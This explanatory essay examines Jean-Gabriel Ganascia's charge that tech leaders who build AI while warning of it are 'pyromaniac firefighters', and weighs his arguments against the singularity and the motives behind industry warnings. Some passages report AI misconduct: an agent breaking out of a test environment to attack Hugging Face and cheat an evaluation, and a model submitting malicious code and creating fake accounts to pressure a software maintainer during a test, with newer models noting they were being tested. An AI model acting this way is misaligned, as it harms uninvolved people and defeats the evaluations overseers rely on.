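# Pyromaniac firefighters: Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's charge against tech leaders who build AI and warn of it

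## What did Ganascia accuse tech leaders of, and whom did he mean?

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (born 1955) is a French computer scientist who also trained as a philosopher. He became a professor in Paris in 1988, researched artificial intelligence at the LIP6 computer science laboratory, and from 2016 chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. In 2017 Seuil published his *Le mythe de la singularité*, a critical essay whose subtitle asks whether we should fear artificial intelligence. His answer was broadly no, or at least not for the reasons that famous people were then giving. Some of those people were building the technology they warned about, and Ganascia compared them to the *pompier pyromane*, the firefighter who starts fires.

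### Singularity, superintelligence, AGI

The technological singularity is a supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence and history breaks with the past. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (Leroux and Larivée, 2025) traces its modern use to the mathematician John von Neumann, who described technical progress becoming too fast and too complex for people to follow. In October 2024, in Visionary Marketing's interview *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?*, Ganascia went through differing accounts of what happens next with the marketing writer Yann Gourvennec. In these accounts, machines replace humanity, or they enslave it, or people merge with machines and copy their minds onto computers.

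Superintelligence is a more modest idea: an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which could arrive gradually, without any break in history. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work; Fortune (2025) described it as "human-or-better intelligence". Ganascia distinguishes AGI, which does not involve copying minds onto computers, from the singularity. He told Gourvennec that researchers already imitate particular mental functions, and that believers in AGI expect researchers to imitate all such functions one day, which would make superintelligence possible.

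He rejects AGI too, but in his 2017 book he criticizes the singularity by name. The distinction matters when judging the book, because a person can fear superintelligence and still think the singularity is nonsense.

### The image

French speakers call someone a *pompier pyromane* when that person causes or worsens the danger they claim to fight. Fire services occasionally catch a literal one, a member who lights fires and then helps fight them. In politics, the phrase can describe a minister who inflames a dispute and then offers to settle it.

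French also has the word *incendiaire* for a person who sets fires on purpose, whereas a *pyromane*, strictly speaking, acts on a compulsion. Everyday usage blurs the two, so a "pyromaniac firefighter" could be either a schemer or someone who cannot stop setting fires, though a single noun is weak evidence for either reading.

Philippe Leroux and Serge Larivée, a doctoral student and a professor at the Université de Montréal, attribute the charge to Ganascia. They write that they took from his book the notion of the *pompier pyromane* as applied to the singularity's "crieurs d'alarme", the people crying alarm, but they paraphrase the passage rather than quote it. They also credit him with several guesses about motive (human excess, publicity, political gain), the first of which sounds more like a compulsion than a deliberate strategy.

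The image of pyromaniac firefighters may not have been what struck the book's first readers. The neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari reviewed the book on Le blog de Ben Ari in July 2017, in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*. He criticized the futurist Ray Kurzweil and praised Ganascia for noticing how closely belief in the singularity resembles monotheistic religion. Neither his review nor the publisher's summary mentions firefighters. The summary presents the singularity as a new millenarianism, a belief in a coming end of the present age.

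### Whom does it fit?

The book discusses three groups that are easy to confuse because all of them talked about very powerful machines. The first is the prophets of the singularity: Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Bostrom. The second is public figures who voiced alarm. Two years before the book, the French scientist Joël de Rosnay (2015) named Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk together as people who considered AI one of humanity's greatest threats. The third is the large digital companies. Leroux and Larivée report that Ganascia had in mind the GAFAM (Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft) and the NATU (Netflix, Airbnb, Tesla and Uber).

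A pyromaniac firefighter, in the plain sense, must both help build advanced AI and warn the public about it. Here is where the main figures stood on both counts in 2017.

| Name | Part in building AI | Public stance |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Led a project at Google | Predicted the singularity and mostly welcomed it |
| Hans Moravec | Built robots | Expected machines to succeed humans, without much regret |
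| Nick Bostrom | None; philosopher | Warned of superintelligence at book length |
| Stephen Hawking | None; physicist | Warned |
| Bill Gates | Co-founded Microsoft but no longer ran it | Warned |
| Elon Musk | Co-founded OpenAI; ran Tesla | Warned, often and loudly |
| Google's head of AI | Ran the work | Attacked the warnings |

Only Musk fully fits the charge of building AI while warning of it. Gates fits partly, since he kept his ties to a company that was investing heavily in AI. Hawking and Bostrom ran no AI company, so the charge doesn't apply to them. Kurzweil built AI, but he promoted its benefits. Leroux and Larivée list him at the start of their article among the people worried by technology, then report a few pages later that he considers the coming change good for humans.

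The charge fits the companies worst of all, though people usually hear it as one against "Big Tech". *Google’s AI boss blasts Musk’s scare tactics on machine takeover* (The Star, September 2017) described Musk as AI's most famous Cassandra and reported that researchers at Google, Facebook and other AI companies found his warnings irritating. John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, criticised them in public. So the firms with the most AI were mostly trying to calm people's fears that year. Netflix, Airbnb and Uber aren't known for warning about the end of humanity.

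The image of 2017, then, is really a portrait of one man with a crowd painted in behind him.

### What is burning?

An accusation of arson needs a fire, and it is surprisingly hard to say what the fire is here.

Ganascia holds that the singularity is a myth, so the fire in his metaphor can't quite be the technology itself, though that is the obvious reading. He can still argue on tech leaders' own terms that they are building the very machines they warn are dangerous. This is a good argument that they are inconsistent, but it doesn't settle whether the machines are dangerous.

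Perhaps the fire in Ganascia's metaphor is public fear. The people crying alarm would then start the fire themselves and present themselves as the experts who can be trusted to put it out. This reading fits the phrase "crieurs d'alarme", and it holds even if the singularity is a myth, because no machine has to become dangerous. It also changes who is guilty. Hawking, for example, had no remedy to sell, though he frightened as many people as anyone.

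The fire could also be the growing power of the companies, which is the danger Ganascia himself takes seriously. Talking about the book in La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, he dismissed the idea that machines will suddenly seize power and said the realistic dangers were political. Democratic states have territories and rules, he argued, whereas the digital world gives enormous power to forces that answer to no one. In *Vivre parmi les machines intelligentes*, the philosopher Roger-Pol Droit found the same thought in a Ganascia book he reviewed, which says that commentators fix on imaginary threats while nobody protests against projects that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have openly announced and that would bypass individual choice.

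This reading of the idiom is a little strained, because tech leaders do not claim to be fighting their own power. It fits one case very well, that of Musk, whose company Neuralink develops brain implants. According to Ganascia, Musk reasons that computers will soon be cleverer than people and will take over, so people must strengthen their brains to keep up. Ganascia told La Réserve Magazine that even if implants meant to protect people in this way were possible, they would be terrifying, because whoever controlled the device could put anything into the wearer's brain, or erase all of it.

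His remarks therefore suggest that the fire in his metaphor is mostly corporate power, and that public fear hides it. This position is coherent, but the image first suggests a different one.

### Two accusations in one picture

Leroux and Larivée open with the puzzle that makes the image of pyromaniac firefighters attractive. They observe that the people sounding the alarm are also putting astronomical sums into projects that might bring about the singularity. They ask whether this is inconsistent ("Incohérence?"), but within a few lines they turn from hypocrisy to strategy, arguing that a company that warns about its own creations keeps up a respectable appearance in case something goes wrong.

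The strategy charge is that tech leaders warn about AI because the warnings bring them publicity, money or power. The hypocrisy charge is that building AI is inconsistent with believing one's own warnings about it. In their pure forms, the two charges need opposite things to be true of the speaker, even though a firefighter who starts fires seems guilty of both, since he wins applause and betrays his job. If Musk's warnings were only salesmanship, he would not believe them, so he would be lying but not inconsistent in building AI. If he does believe them, the publicity does not explain why he builds it.

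Motives are surely often mixed. A founder may think the danger is real and also notice that talking about it impresses investors. Even so, whether the founder meant a warning and whether it helped the business require separate evidence, because proof of one doesn't settle the other.

Ganascia's scepticism about the singularity also matters to the strategy charge but not to the hypocrisy charge. The hypocrisy charge assumes that Musk believes his own warnings, so whether it holds against him doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. The strategy charge is stronger if the danger is imaginary, because there is then more need for another explanation of why clever people keep bringing it up. Critics tend to overestimate how much stronger, though, since those people may simply be wrong.

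### From Musk to Altman

In 2017 the image had one good target. By the middle of 2023 it had several, and two short public texts show the change.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They raised the possibility that non-human minds might replace people and that humans might lose control of civilisation. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Musk, who founded an AI company, xAI, that year.

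On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Such a risk is called existential, meaning that it threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The statement contained no request to stop building AI. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio, Gates and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

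The May statement fits Ganascia's image of pyromaniac firefighters far better than anything available to him in 2017, because the heads of three leading AI companies jointly warned that their line of work might kill everyone. The March letter fits it poorly, except in Musk's case, because most of its best-known signatories didn't run AI laboratories and all of them were asking for AI development to stop.

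In the 2024 interview, however, Ganascia discussed the March letter. He correctly noted that Altman had not signed it, but did not mention the statement that Altman did sign. He strongly disagreed with the letter, saying that in all his years in the field he had never seen a "non-human mind". Yet the letter's signatories also wrote that such decisions about AI must not be left to unelected tech leaders, which is very nearly Ganascia's own view.

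Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that the public should be wary when people like Altman announce that machines will take over, because they are implying that the experts know best and everyone else should leave matters to them. He accused Altman of mesmerising people and of hiding his intentions behind "a kind of smokescreen", and concluded, "Sam Altman, in fact, is the danger!" He also repeated his objection to Musk's implants in stronger terms, saying that Musk would decide what went into people's heads and that the result would be the worst dictatorship ever imagined.

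But in the same conversation, Ganascia also described Altman as fascinated by these machines, like many engineers at the big digital companies, and therefore convinced that there is no limit to what they will do. Such sincere belief is hard to reconcile with the smokescreen accusation, unless Altman is sometimes dazzled and sometimes calculating. Ganascia did not say which he thought mattered more. Seven years after the book, his account still included both calculation and compulsion.

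Altman and Musk, his two main targets, have since adopted the term "singularity", which he called a myth. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk wrote much the same on X. The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The news frightened some people, while others called it a marketing stunt. By October, the French trade-union magazine NVO was also describing the warnings as a strategy, though without the firefighter metaphor. NVO's *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026) argues that researchers have repeatedly refuted the belief that AI might endanger human existence, and that this belief lets the tech giants steer public debate and influence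 how governments regulate them.

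## Is the singularity a myth, as Ganascia argues?

Five arguments against the singularity are attributed to Ganascia, though not all of the attributions are certain. He has said in interviews and articles that machines have no will, that intelligence is plural, and that the fear of machines seizing power is an ancient myth. Leroux and Larivée credit him with a fourth argument, that machines only process what people already know. They present the fifth, about Moore's law, without citing him for it, although they say that all three parts of their article refer to his 2017 book. They added the appeals to Thomas Kuhn, Karl Popper and Robert Merton, three theorists of how science works.

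### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who doubts the singularity, writes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the number has doubled roughly every two years since 1975.

If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it would grow from one million to 32 million in ten years, about a billion in twenty and about a trillion in forty. This trend cannot continue forever. A large chip now holds around 100 billion transistors, and a cubic centimetre of silicon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. After 39 more doublings, or 78 years, a chip would need more transistors than there are atoms in that cubic centimetre.

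Leroux and Larivée make the simpler objection that singularity writers date the event by extending Moore's law, an observed trend that must sooner or later hit a physical limit. They conclude that the dates have little behind them. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil uses Moore's law as a template but holds that the overall curve depends on a succession of technologies, each building on the last, so another would take over if silicon stalled. This answers the objection about physical limits only if a successor always turns up. His wider evidence isn't strong either. Ben-Ari pointed out in his review of Ganascia's book that Kurzweil's smooth curve of evolution ignores five or six mass extinctions.

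Their other objection is that the reasoning contradicts itself. Believers assume that Moore's law will continue smoothly, and from this continuity they predict a rupture in history. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) contains a good answer, which goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. While people do the research, that means every two calendar years. Now suppose that programs take over the research, at first at a human pace, and run on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next takes six months, and so on:

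2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The rule never changes, yet the number of doublings grows without limit before the fourth year ends. So a smooth trend can predict a rupture, and the charge of contradiction fails. The sum is still not a forecast, because physical limits would stop the series long before infinity, as the same paper acknowledges, and the calculation assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, with no waiting for factories or experiments.

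There is now some evidence about the first step. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. This resembles the move from 2 to 1 in the series above. A runaway would need the halvings to continue. If the pace doubles once and then holds, growth is still exponential, with a shorter doubling time. Outsiders have limited means of checking the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, AI is already speeding up AI research, which is the feedback that Solomonoff's argument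 needs.

The critics have a stronger case about what Moore's law measures, because computation is a poor measure of intelligence. A chess program that examines every possible continuation faces about 35 legal moves at each turn, so looking one turn further ahead takes about 35 times as much computation. Ten years of Moore's law multiplies computation by 32, which is not quite enough to look one extra turn ahead.

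Leroux and Larivée go further, arguing that more computing power makes processing faster but produces nothing new in kind. Walsh similarly argues that a dog would be unlikely to play chess however fast it thought. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the reply that a machine might also acquire better ways of representing a problem, and so surpass people in the quality of its thinking as well as the speed. Even if that is right, nobody can predict from a graph of transistor counts when such an improvement would come. METR's estimate is better evidence than Kurzweil's curve because it concerns what the models can do.

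### Do machines only process what people already know?

Leroux and Larivée take from Ganascia the argument that a machine cannot make discoveries of its own, however fast it becomes. They reason that everything an AI produces comes from human data and expertise, and that processing existing knowledge does not add to it. In their example, an AI that detects a cancer on an X-ray applies medical knowledge that doctors have transferred to it. They wrote in 2025 that AI could not make scientific progress by itself.

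By late 2026 this was untenable. On 23 November Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explained that the conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant takes relatively few operations to compute even for large tables. The permanent looks simpler, but Anthropic's proof establishes that the number of additions and multiplications it requires for an *n* × *n* table grows at least as fast as exp(*c*·(log *n*)^(4/3)), for some positive constant *c*. This eventually exceeds any fixed power *n*^*k*, which equals exp(*k* log *n*), so the permanent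 cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that is polynomial in *n*.

A result from the following day is even harder to reconcile with the argument that a machine can only hand back what experts already know. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications, and researchers have been lowering the exponent since the late 1960s. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, although many experts had been extremely confident that it was 2, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

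Mathematicians create knowledge by proving theorems, even though those theorems were already implicit in the axioms. So the argument can't be rescued by saying that the machine proofs were already implicit in axioms that humans wrote down.

Ganascia probably doesn't hold the view in this hard form. In the 2018 *Artificial Intelligence* issue of The UNESCO Courier, the UN agency's magazine, he wrote that computers were proving theorems or helping to prove them, and that machine learning was automatically constructing knowledge from masses of data. He later told Visionary Marketing, following Alan Turing, that a machine can create, if creating means producing something that takes us by surprise. In the Courier he also described AI's founding conjecture as still open. According to this conjecture, researchers can describe every mental function, including scientific discovery, precisely enough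 to program it. Just before that, he had attributed AGI to a fertile imagination fed by science fiction. The two statements are difficult to reconcile, since a machine that fulfilled the conjecture would be very hard to distinguish from AGI.

A weaker version of the argument holds up. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It is reasonable to doubt that a system that can settle a question about matrix multiplication will do equally well at history or town planning. This doubt concerns where AI is reliable, and it is compatible with AI making many discoveries.

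### Pascal's calculating machine

Ganascia draws his argument about will from Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician who built a mechanical calculator in the 1640s. Pascal wrote that the effects of his machine came nearer to thought than anything animals do, but that nothing it did would justify attributing a will to it, as we do to animals. Ganascia thinks computers also have no will, though they may outdo us at chess, Go and recognising faces.

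In the Courier, he concluded that machines pose no existential threat. He argued that they have no will of their own and remain subject to the objectives people give them. His unstated premise is that only a machine with a will could threaten humanity. He told Visionary Marketing that he would worry about a machine such as a self-driving car that refused to take its passenger to the beach because there was too much sand, and went to the cinema instead. He said such a car would be a disaster, but that fortunately it doesn't exist.

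But a perfectly obedient car can still cause a disaster. If its only instruction is to reach the beach as fast as possible, it might drive through a crowd. AI safety researchers have generalised this worry. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes self-improvement as an instrumental goal of almost any AGI, meaning a step that helps with nearly any final aim. On this view, the danger begins when people assign an objective to a very capable machine, so it is odd to offer that objective as reassurance.

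*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) analyses a small real case from July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a cybersecurity test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, although when they asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

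Explaining what went wrong doesn't require deciding whether Claude Mythos 5 had a will, and it makes no difference to the maintainer whether it did. Ganascia could reply that humans were responsible because they designed the test and switched off the safeguards. He would be right, but something humans are responsible for can still be dangerous, such as a dam that could burst.

### One intelligence or many?

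Ganascia next draws on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed that people have several distinct intelligences. Ganascia adds that brain scans show different areas at work in different people, depending on their genes and upbringing. He concludes that because intelligence varies in this way from person to person, it cannot be general, and there is no single thing for a machine to have more of.

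The conclusion about machines doesn't follow, even though the premises may well be true. Suppose intelligence consists of ten separate abilities that can't be added into a total. A machine better than every human at all ten would still have surpassed us. Ganascia nearly grants this. He told Visionary Marketing that machines might well come to emulate every cognitive capacity better than humans do, but that they still wouldn't be more intelligent than us because they have no consciousness. He is entitled to use "intelligent" that way, but doing so offers little reassurance to someone worried that machines will outplan, outargue and outhack people.

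People who believe in AGI usually use "general" to mean broad. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses a commentary in *Nature* which declared that AGI had already arrived. The commentary applied the standard that people apply to one another, breadth and depth across many domains, and did not require perfection. Salvaggio rejects the claim, which he traces to functionalism, a theory of mind in which what counts is how a system behaves. He does not accept that behaving as if one thinks amounts to thinking. The dispute is more about what to call the models than about what they can do.

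*Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle. These are two separate claims, because talk of AGI might well distract regulators from existing systems even if AGI is possible. The claim about distraction is close to Ganascia's own complaint about imaginary threats.

### The shape of a religious story

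Ganascia likes to point out that the story is old. He told La Réserve Magazine that he saw nothing to fear in the "ancestral myth of the creature turning against the creator", and in the Courier he mentioned the golem, a figure in Jewish folklore brought to life by its maker. The parallel with monotheism that Ben-Ari praised rests on the promise of a better world. The argument is that the singularity has the same form as these stories, that hope and fear produce such stories without evidence, and that we should therefore attribute the singularity to hope and fear too.

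There is plenty of material for reading the singularity as a myth. *Making AI Inevitable* documents that Kurzweil calls the singularity our "destiny" and sees the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change in the spread of order, from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to the merging of human and machine minds. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* applies the vocabulary of the last days to the AI industry. It quotes Sam Altman saying that "we are past the event horizon" and that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

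But a prediction can resemble a myth and still be true. Towns do flood, even though flood myths are ancient. Nuclear war would bring fire from the sky and the end of an age, as in a myth, and Leroux and Larivée themselves complain that singularity enthusiasts rarely mention it. Once other arguments have shown that the evidence for a belief is thin, the religious comparison can explain why people hold it so firmly. It works quite well against Kurzweil's claim of destiny, but rebutting METR's estimate or the institute's test would take evidence of the same kind.

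### Kuhn, Popper and Merton

Leroux and Larivée add arguments that belief in the singularity is unscientific. Kuhn held that scientists work within a shared framework, a paradigm, until unsolved puzzles accumulate and a new framework replaces it. Leroux and Larivée argue that a world in which autonomous robots answer every question forever would have no more such revolutions, and so the singularity abandons one of the foundations of science. But a forecast of very capable machines need not include a final paradigm. A machine doing science could overturn its own framework, possibly quite often. Kuhn was also describing how human science had changed in the past, which is an odd basis for ruling out a future.

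Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Leroux and Larivée object that believers offer so many versions of the singularity (uploaded minds, biotechnology, conscious robots) and so many dates that nothing could count against them. By their account, the novelist Vernor Vinge first expected it in 2023, then said he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030. The complaint is fair against people who replace each failed date with a later one, but a forecast with a date can be refuted. Ganascia treated Vinge's forecast that way in 2024, when he remarked that 2023 had passed without a singularity. Leroux and Larivée's own claim that AI could not make scientific progress by itself also met Popper's standard, because it was clear enough for events to refute it, and they did.

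They take from Merton the norm of disinterestedness, that scientists should work for knowledge and not for reward, and they suspect that the singularity's promoters break it. Perhaps the promoters do, but people who stand to gain from a claim can still be right. For example, the article describes how the head of Nvidia declared Moore's law dead in 2022, and the head of Intel declared it alive within days. Both had new chips to sell, so anyone who wanted to know which of them was right had to look at the chips.

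### Slow effects, and danger without a singularity

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a better case for calm than any of the five arguments, partly because they concede so much. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. They argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and work out who is liable before a more capable model changes patient care. If they are right, METR's doubling could continue for some time while daily life changed only as fast as institutions did. They still want those institutions reformed, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

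This fits Ganascia's temperament better than his arguments about machines do. He told La Réserve Magazine that technology determines nothing and that people remain free to choose the society they want. *Can Intelligence Explode?* similarly names disinclination, or unwillingness to go ahead, as the most likely obstacle to a singularity, though still not a very likely one. The experience of 2026 only modestly supports his optimism about human control. Slow institutions delay a technology's benefits and can also be slow to notice its problems.

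Even if Ganascia is right that the singularity is a myth, machines could still become superintelligent. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) breaks the idea of a singularity down into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. A singularity requires all three, so a critic needs to refute only one. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence as the next step in evolution, but rejects discontinuity. If he is correct, there will be superintelligent machines without a singularity.

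Warnings about superintelligence rest on far fewer assumptions than Kurzweil's predictions do. In one hypothetical case, AI improves steadily for thirty years, companies and governments adopt it at their usual pace, and by the end systems more capable than people run laboratories, power grids and armies. No year in that period would count as a singularity, but whether people could still correct those systems or switch them off would be an urgent question. Moore's law, mind uploading and Vinge's dates would not help answer it.

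Bengio's record shows how someone can hold both opinions. In *Superintelligence*, he responded to predictions in newspaper headlines from January 2022 that machines would be a billion times smarter than the human brain by mid-century. He wrote that the best AI researchers could not seriously make such predictions outside a science fiction film. In March 2023 he signed the letter asking laboratories to pause, and nothing in the letter required him to take that back.

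## Do the warnings serve the companies that issue them?

Leroux and Larivée list three motives from Ganascia's book in one sentence, without elaborating: an addiction to human excess, publicity for the companies, and political gain. To show that the warnings are strategic, a critic has to explain how frightening people would bring each benefit, and then show that leaders issue the warnings to get it. The explanations are easy to supply, but there is much less evidence about the leaders' motives.

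### Hubris

"Excess" translates *démesure*, which is close to the Greek idea of hubris. The speaker gains a sense of importance, since a founder who says his machine could end the world is also implying that hardly anyone alive has a more important job.

If hubris is the motive, founders should warn of catastrophe even when they have nothing to sell, and should make equally extravagant claims about AI's benefits. Altman fits both predictions. In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI's founding announcement, quoted by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, described the possible benefits and damage of human-level AI as equally hard to imagine. Private messages in which a founder laughed at the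 danger would count against this explanation.

But people with hubris about their work sincerely believe it is important, so this motive fits poorly with calculated fear-mongering. If hubris explains Altman's warnings, the charge that they are strategic fails against him. Only publicity and political gain can support that charge.

### Publicity

A company that advertises its product as the most powerful ever made sounds like every other company, but when its chief executive says that the product may be too powerful, newspapers print much the same message as news. However, few people want to buy something that threatens them. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, a 2026 opinion piece, addresses the related question of why anyone would promote a product by saying that it will take your job. It argues that the pitch is aimed at investors, governments and the people who buy software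 for large firms.

The timing of the warnings would be useful evidence. Warnings that serve as advertising should cluster around launches and funding rounds, and fade once the money is secure. Altman's faded for a while. In a November 2023 interview he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction. A critic can read this as Altman dropping a sales pitch he no longer needed, but he may also have changed his mind or followed legal advice. The 2015 blog post is harder to explain as advertising because Altman had no AI product then, though he would soon be looking for donors and researchers.

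Some warnings are also easier to check than others. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, traces the American government's 2026 measures to an announcement in April that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, posed serious hacking risks. The announcement was good publicity, but security experts could test the claim, and Anthropic would have looked foolish if Mythos had turned out to be bad at hacking. Nobody can test a warning about extinction in the same way, so a company can exaggerate one with less risk.

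### Political gain

Warnings might help the companies politically by leading to rules that hurt smaller rivals more. If a licence cost $20 million a year in testing, lawyers and paperwork, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Warnings can also bring the companies influence, since a frightened government wants advice and they employ most of the experts. They can also protect the companies from foreign competition. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of existential risk encourages the idea of an arms race, in which the United States must keep dangerous tools away from China.

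Lobbying is better evidence here than speeches. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules for advanced AI, and the governor vetoed it. A company that wanted regulation to keep out newcomers could have supported the bill. But OpenAI's opposition fits a subtler strategy, in which a company asks for regulation in general, resists each actual bill, and gains a reputation for responsibility without having to follow new rules. Gizmodo makes roughly this complaint.

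Older evidence suggests that at least one tech leader expected warnings to harm the industry politically. In *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz recounts that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to get him to tone down his alarm. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would damage the world by pushing into AI.

### Blaming the machine

Leroux and Larivée add the hypothesis that industry giants warn people about their creations, and not about themselves, to keep people's trust. The May 2023 statement on extinction fits this fairly well. It names no company, and a reader who knew nothing else might think AI was a natural hazard.

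The promises made in September 2026 fit Ganascia's charge badly. Amodei committed Anthropic to independent evaluators, and, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Executives who invite evaluators direct suspicion at their own companies, at least if the evaluators are free to publish their findings.

Leroux and Larivée also argue that the companies have much to gain and little to lose from their warnings. If the singularity never arrives, nobody will be angry and most people will be relieved, as they were after the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. The firms would keep their benevolent image and the trust of investors. But the millennium bug is a poor precedent. Programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the lack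 of major failures doesn't prove that the fear was unfounded.

Another difficulty with the hypothesis is that companies are supposed to benefit from warning whether or not disaster comes, so nothing that happens to the world could count against it. Leroux and Larivée, following Popper, make the same complaint about the singularity. The claim that companies have little to lose can be tested, however, and the events of 2026 counted against it.

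### The argument to end all arguments

The AI Now Institute makes a broader case, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres on the grounds that people will not coordinate to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. The institute objects that AGI's supporters can put off explaining how it would solve such problems until it is built, whereas past enthusiasts for technical fixes had to explain how the fix would work.

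It cites as a precedent the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars. Hopes of new weapons and anxiety about Japan helped win support for the programme, which failed to meet its own goals. Fear of a rival can evidently persuade a government to spend money even when nobody has a working product.

The institute argues that warnings have the same effect as promises. Both depict AI as supremely powerful, which encourages people to invest in it and adopt it. This reasoning relies partly on the view that large models can only remix what people have already made, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 refute. The institute's point about Schmidt still holds, because a powerful technology can also serve as an excuse.

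This claim is about effects, however, and would hold even if every warning were sincere. To support its remark that the most vocal worriers have helped the industry, the institute cites an interview with Hinton, who had just left Google. Even if Hinton's warnings raise the value of AI companies, that is not evidence that he issues them for that purpose.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, has made claims about motive that have changed over time. In 2024 he called the fascination with AGI "very religious" and said that talk of it was "about creating God", as Hogg (2025) recounts in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*. This is close to Ganascia's comparison with monotheism, and it portrays the American executives as believers. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Mensch told French journalists that extreme risks were still science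 fiction and that speeches about them were deliberate diversions. He argued that the real near-term danger was influence over how people think and vote, and that the people talking about extreme risks held the tools for it. In June, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "marketing de la peur" (marketing through fear) and of wanting regulation to stop competitors from catching up.

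By late September, Mensch had told the broadcaster CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". This accusation is more serious than his earlier one about science fiction and hard to reconcile with it, because a company can only be negligent about a danger that exists. Mensch could reply that he means the everyday danger of badly contained AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and not the end of humanity, though several of the year's warnings were about agents getting out of containment.

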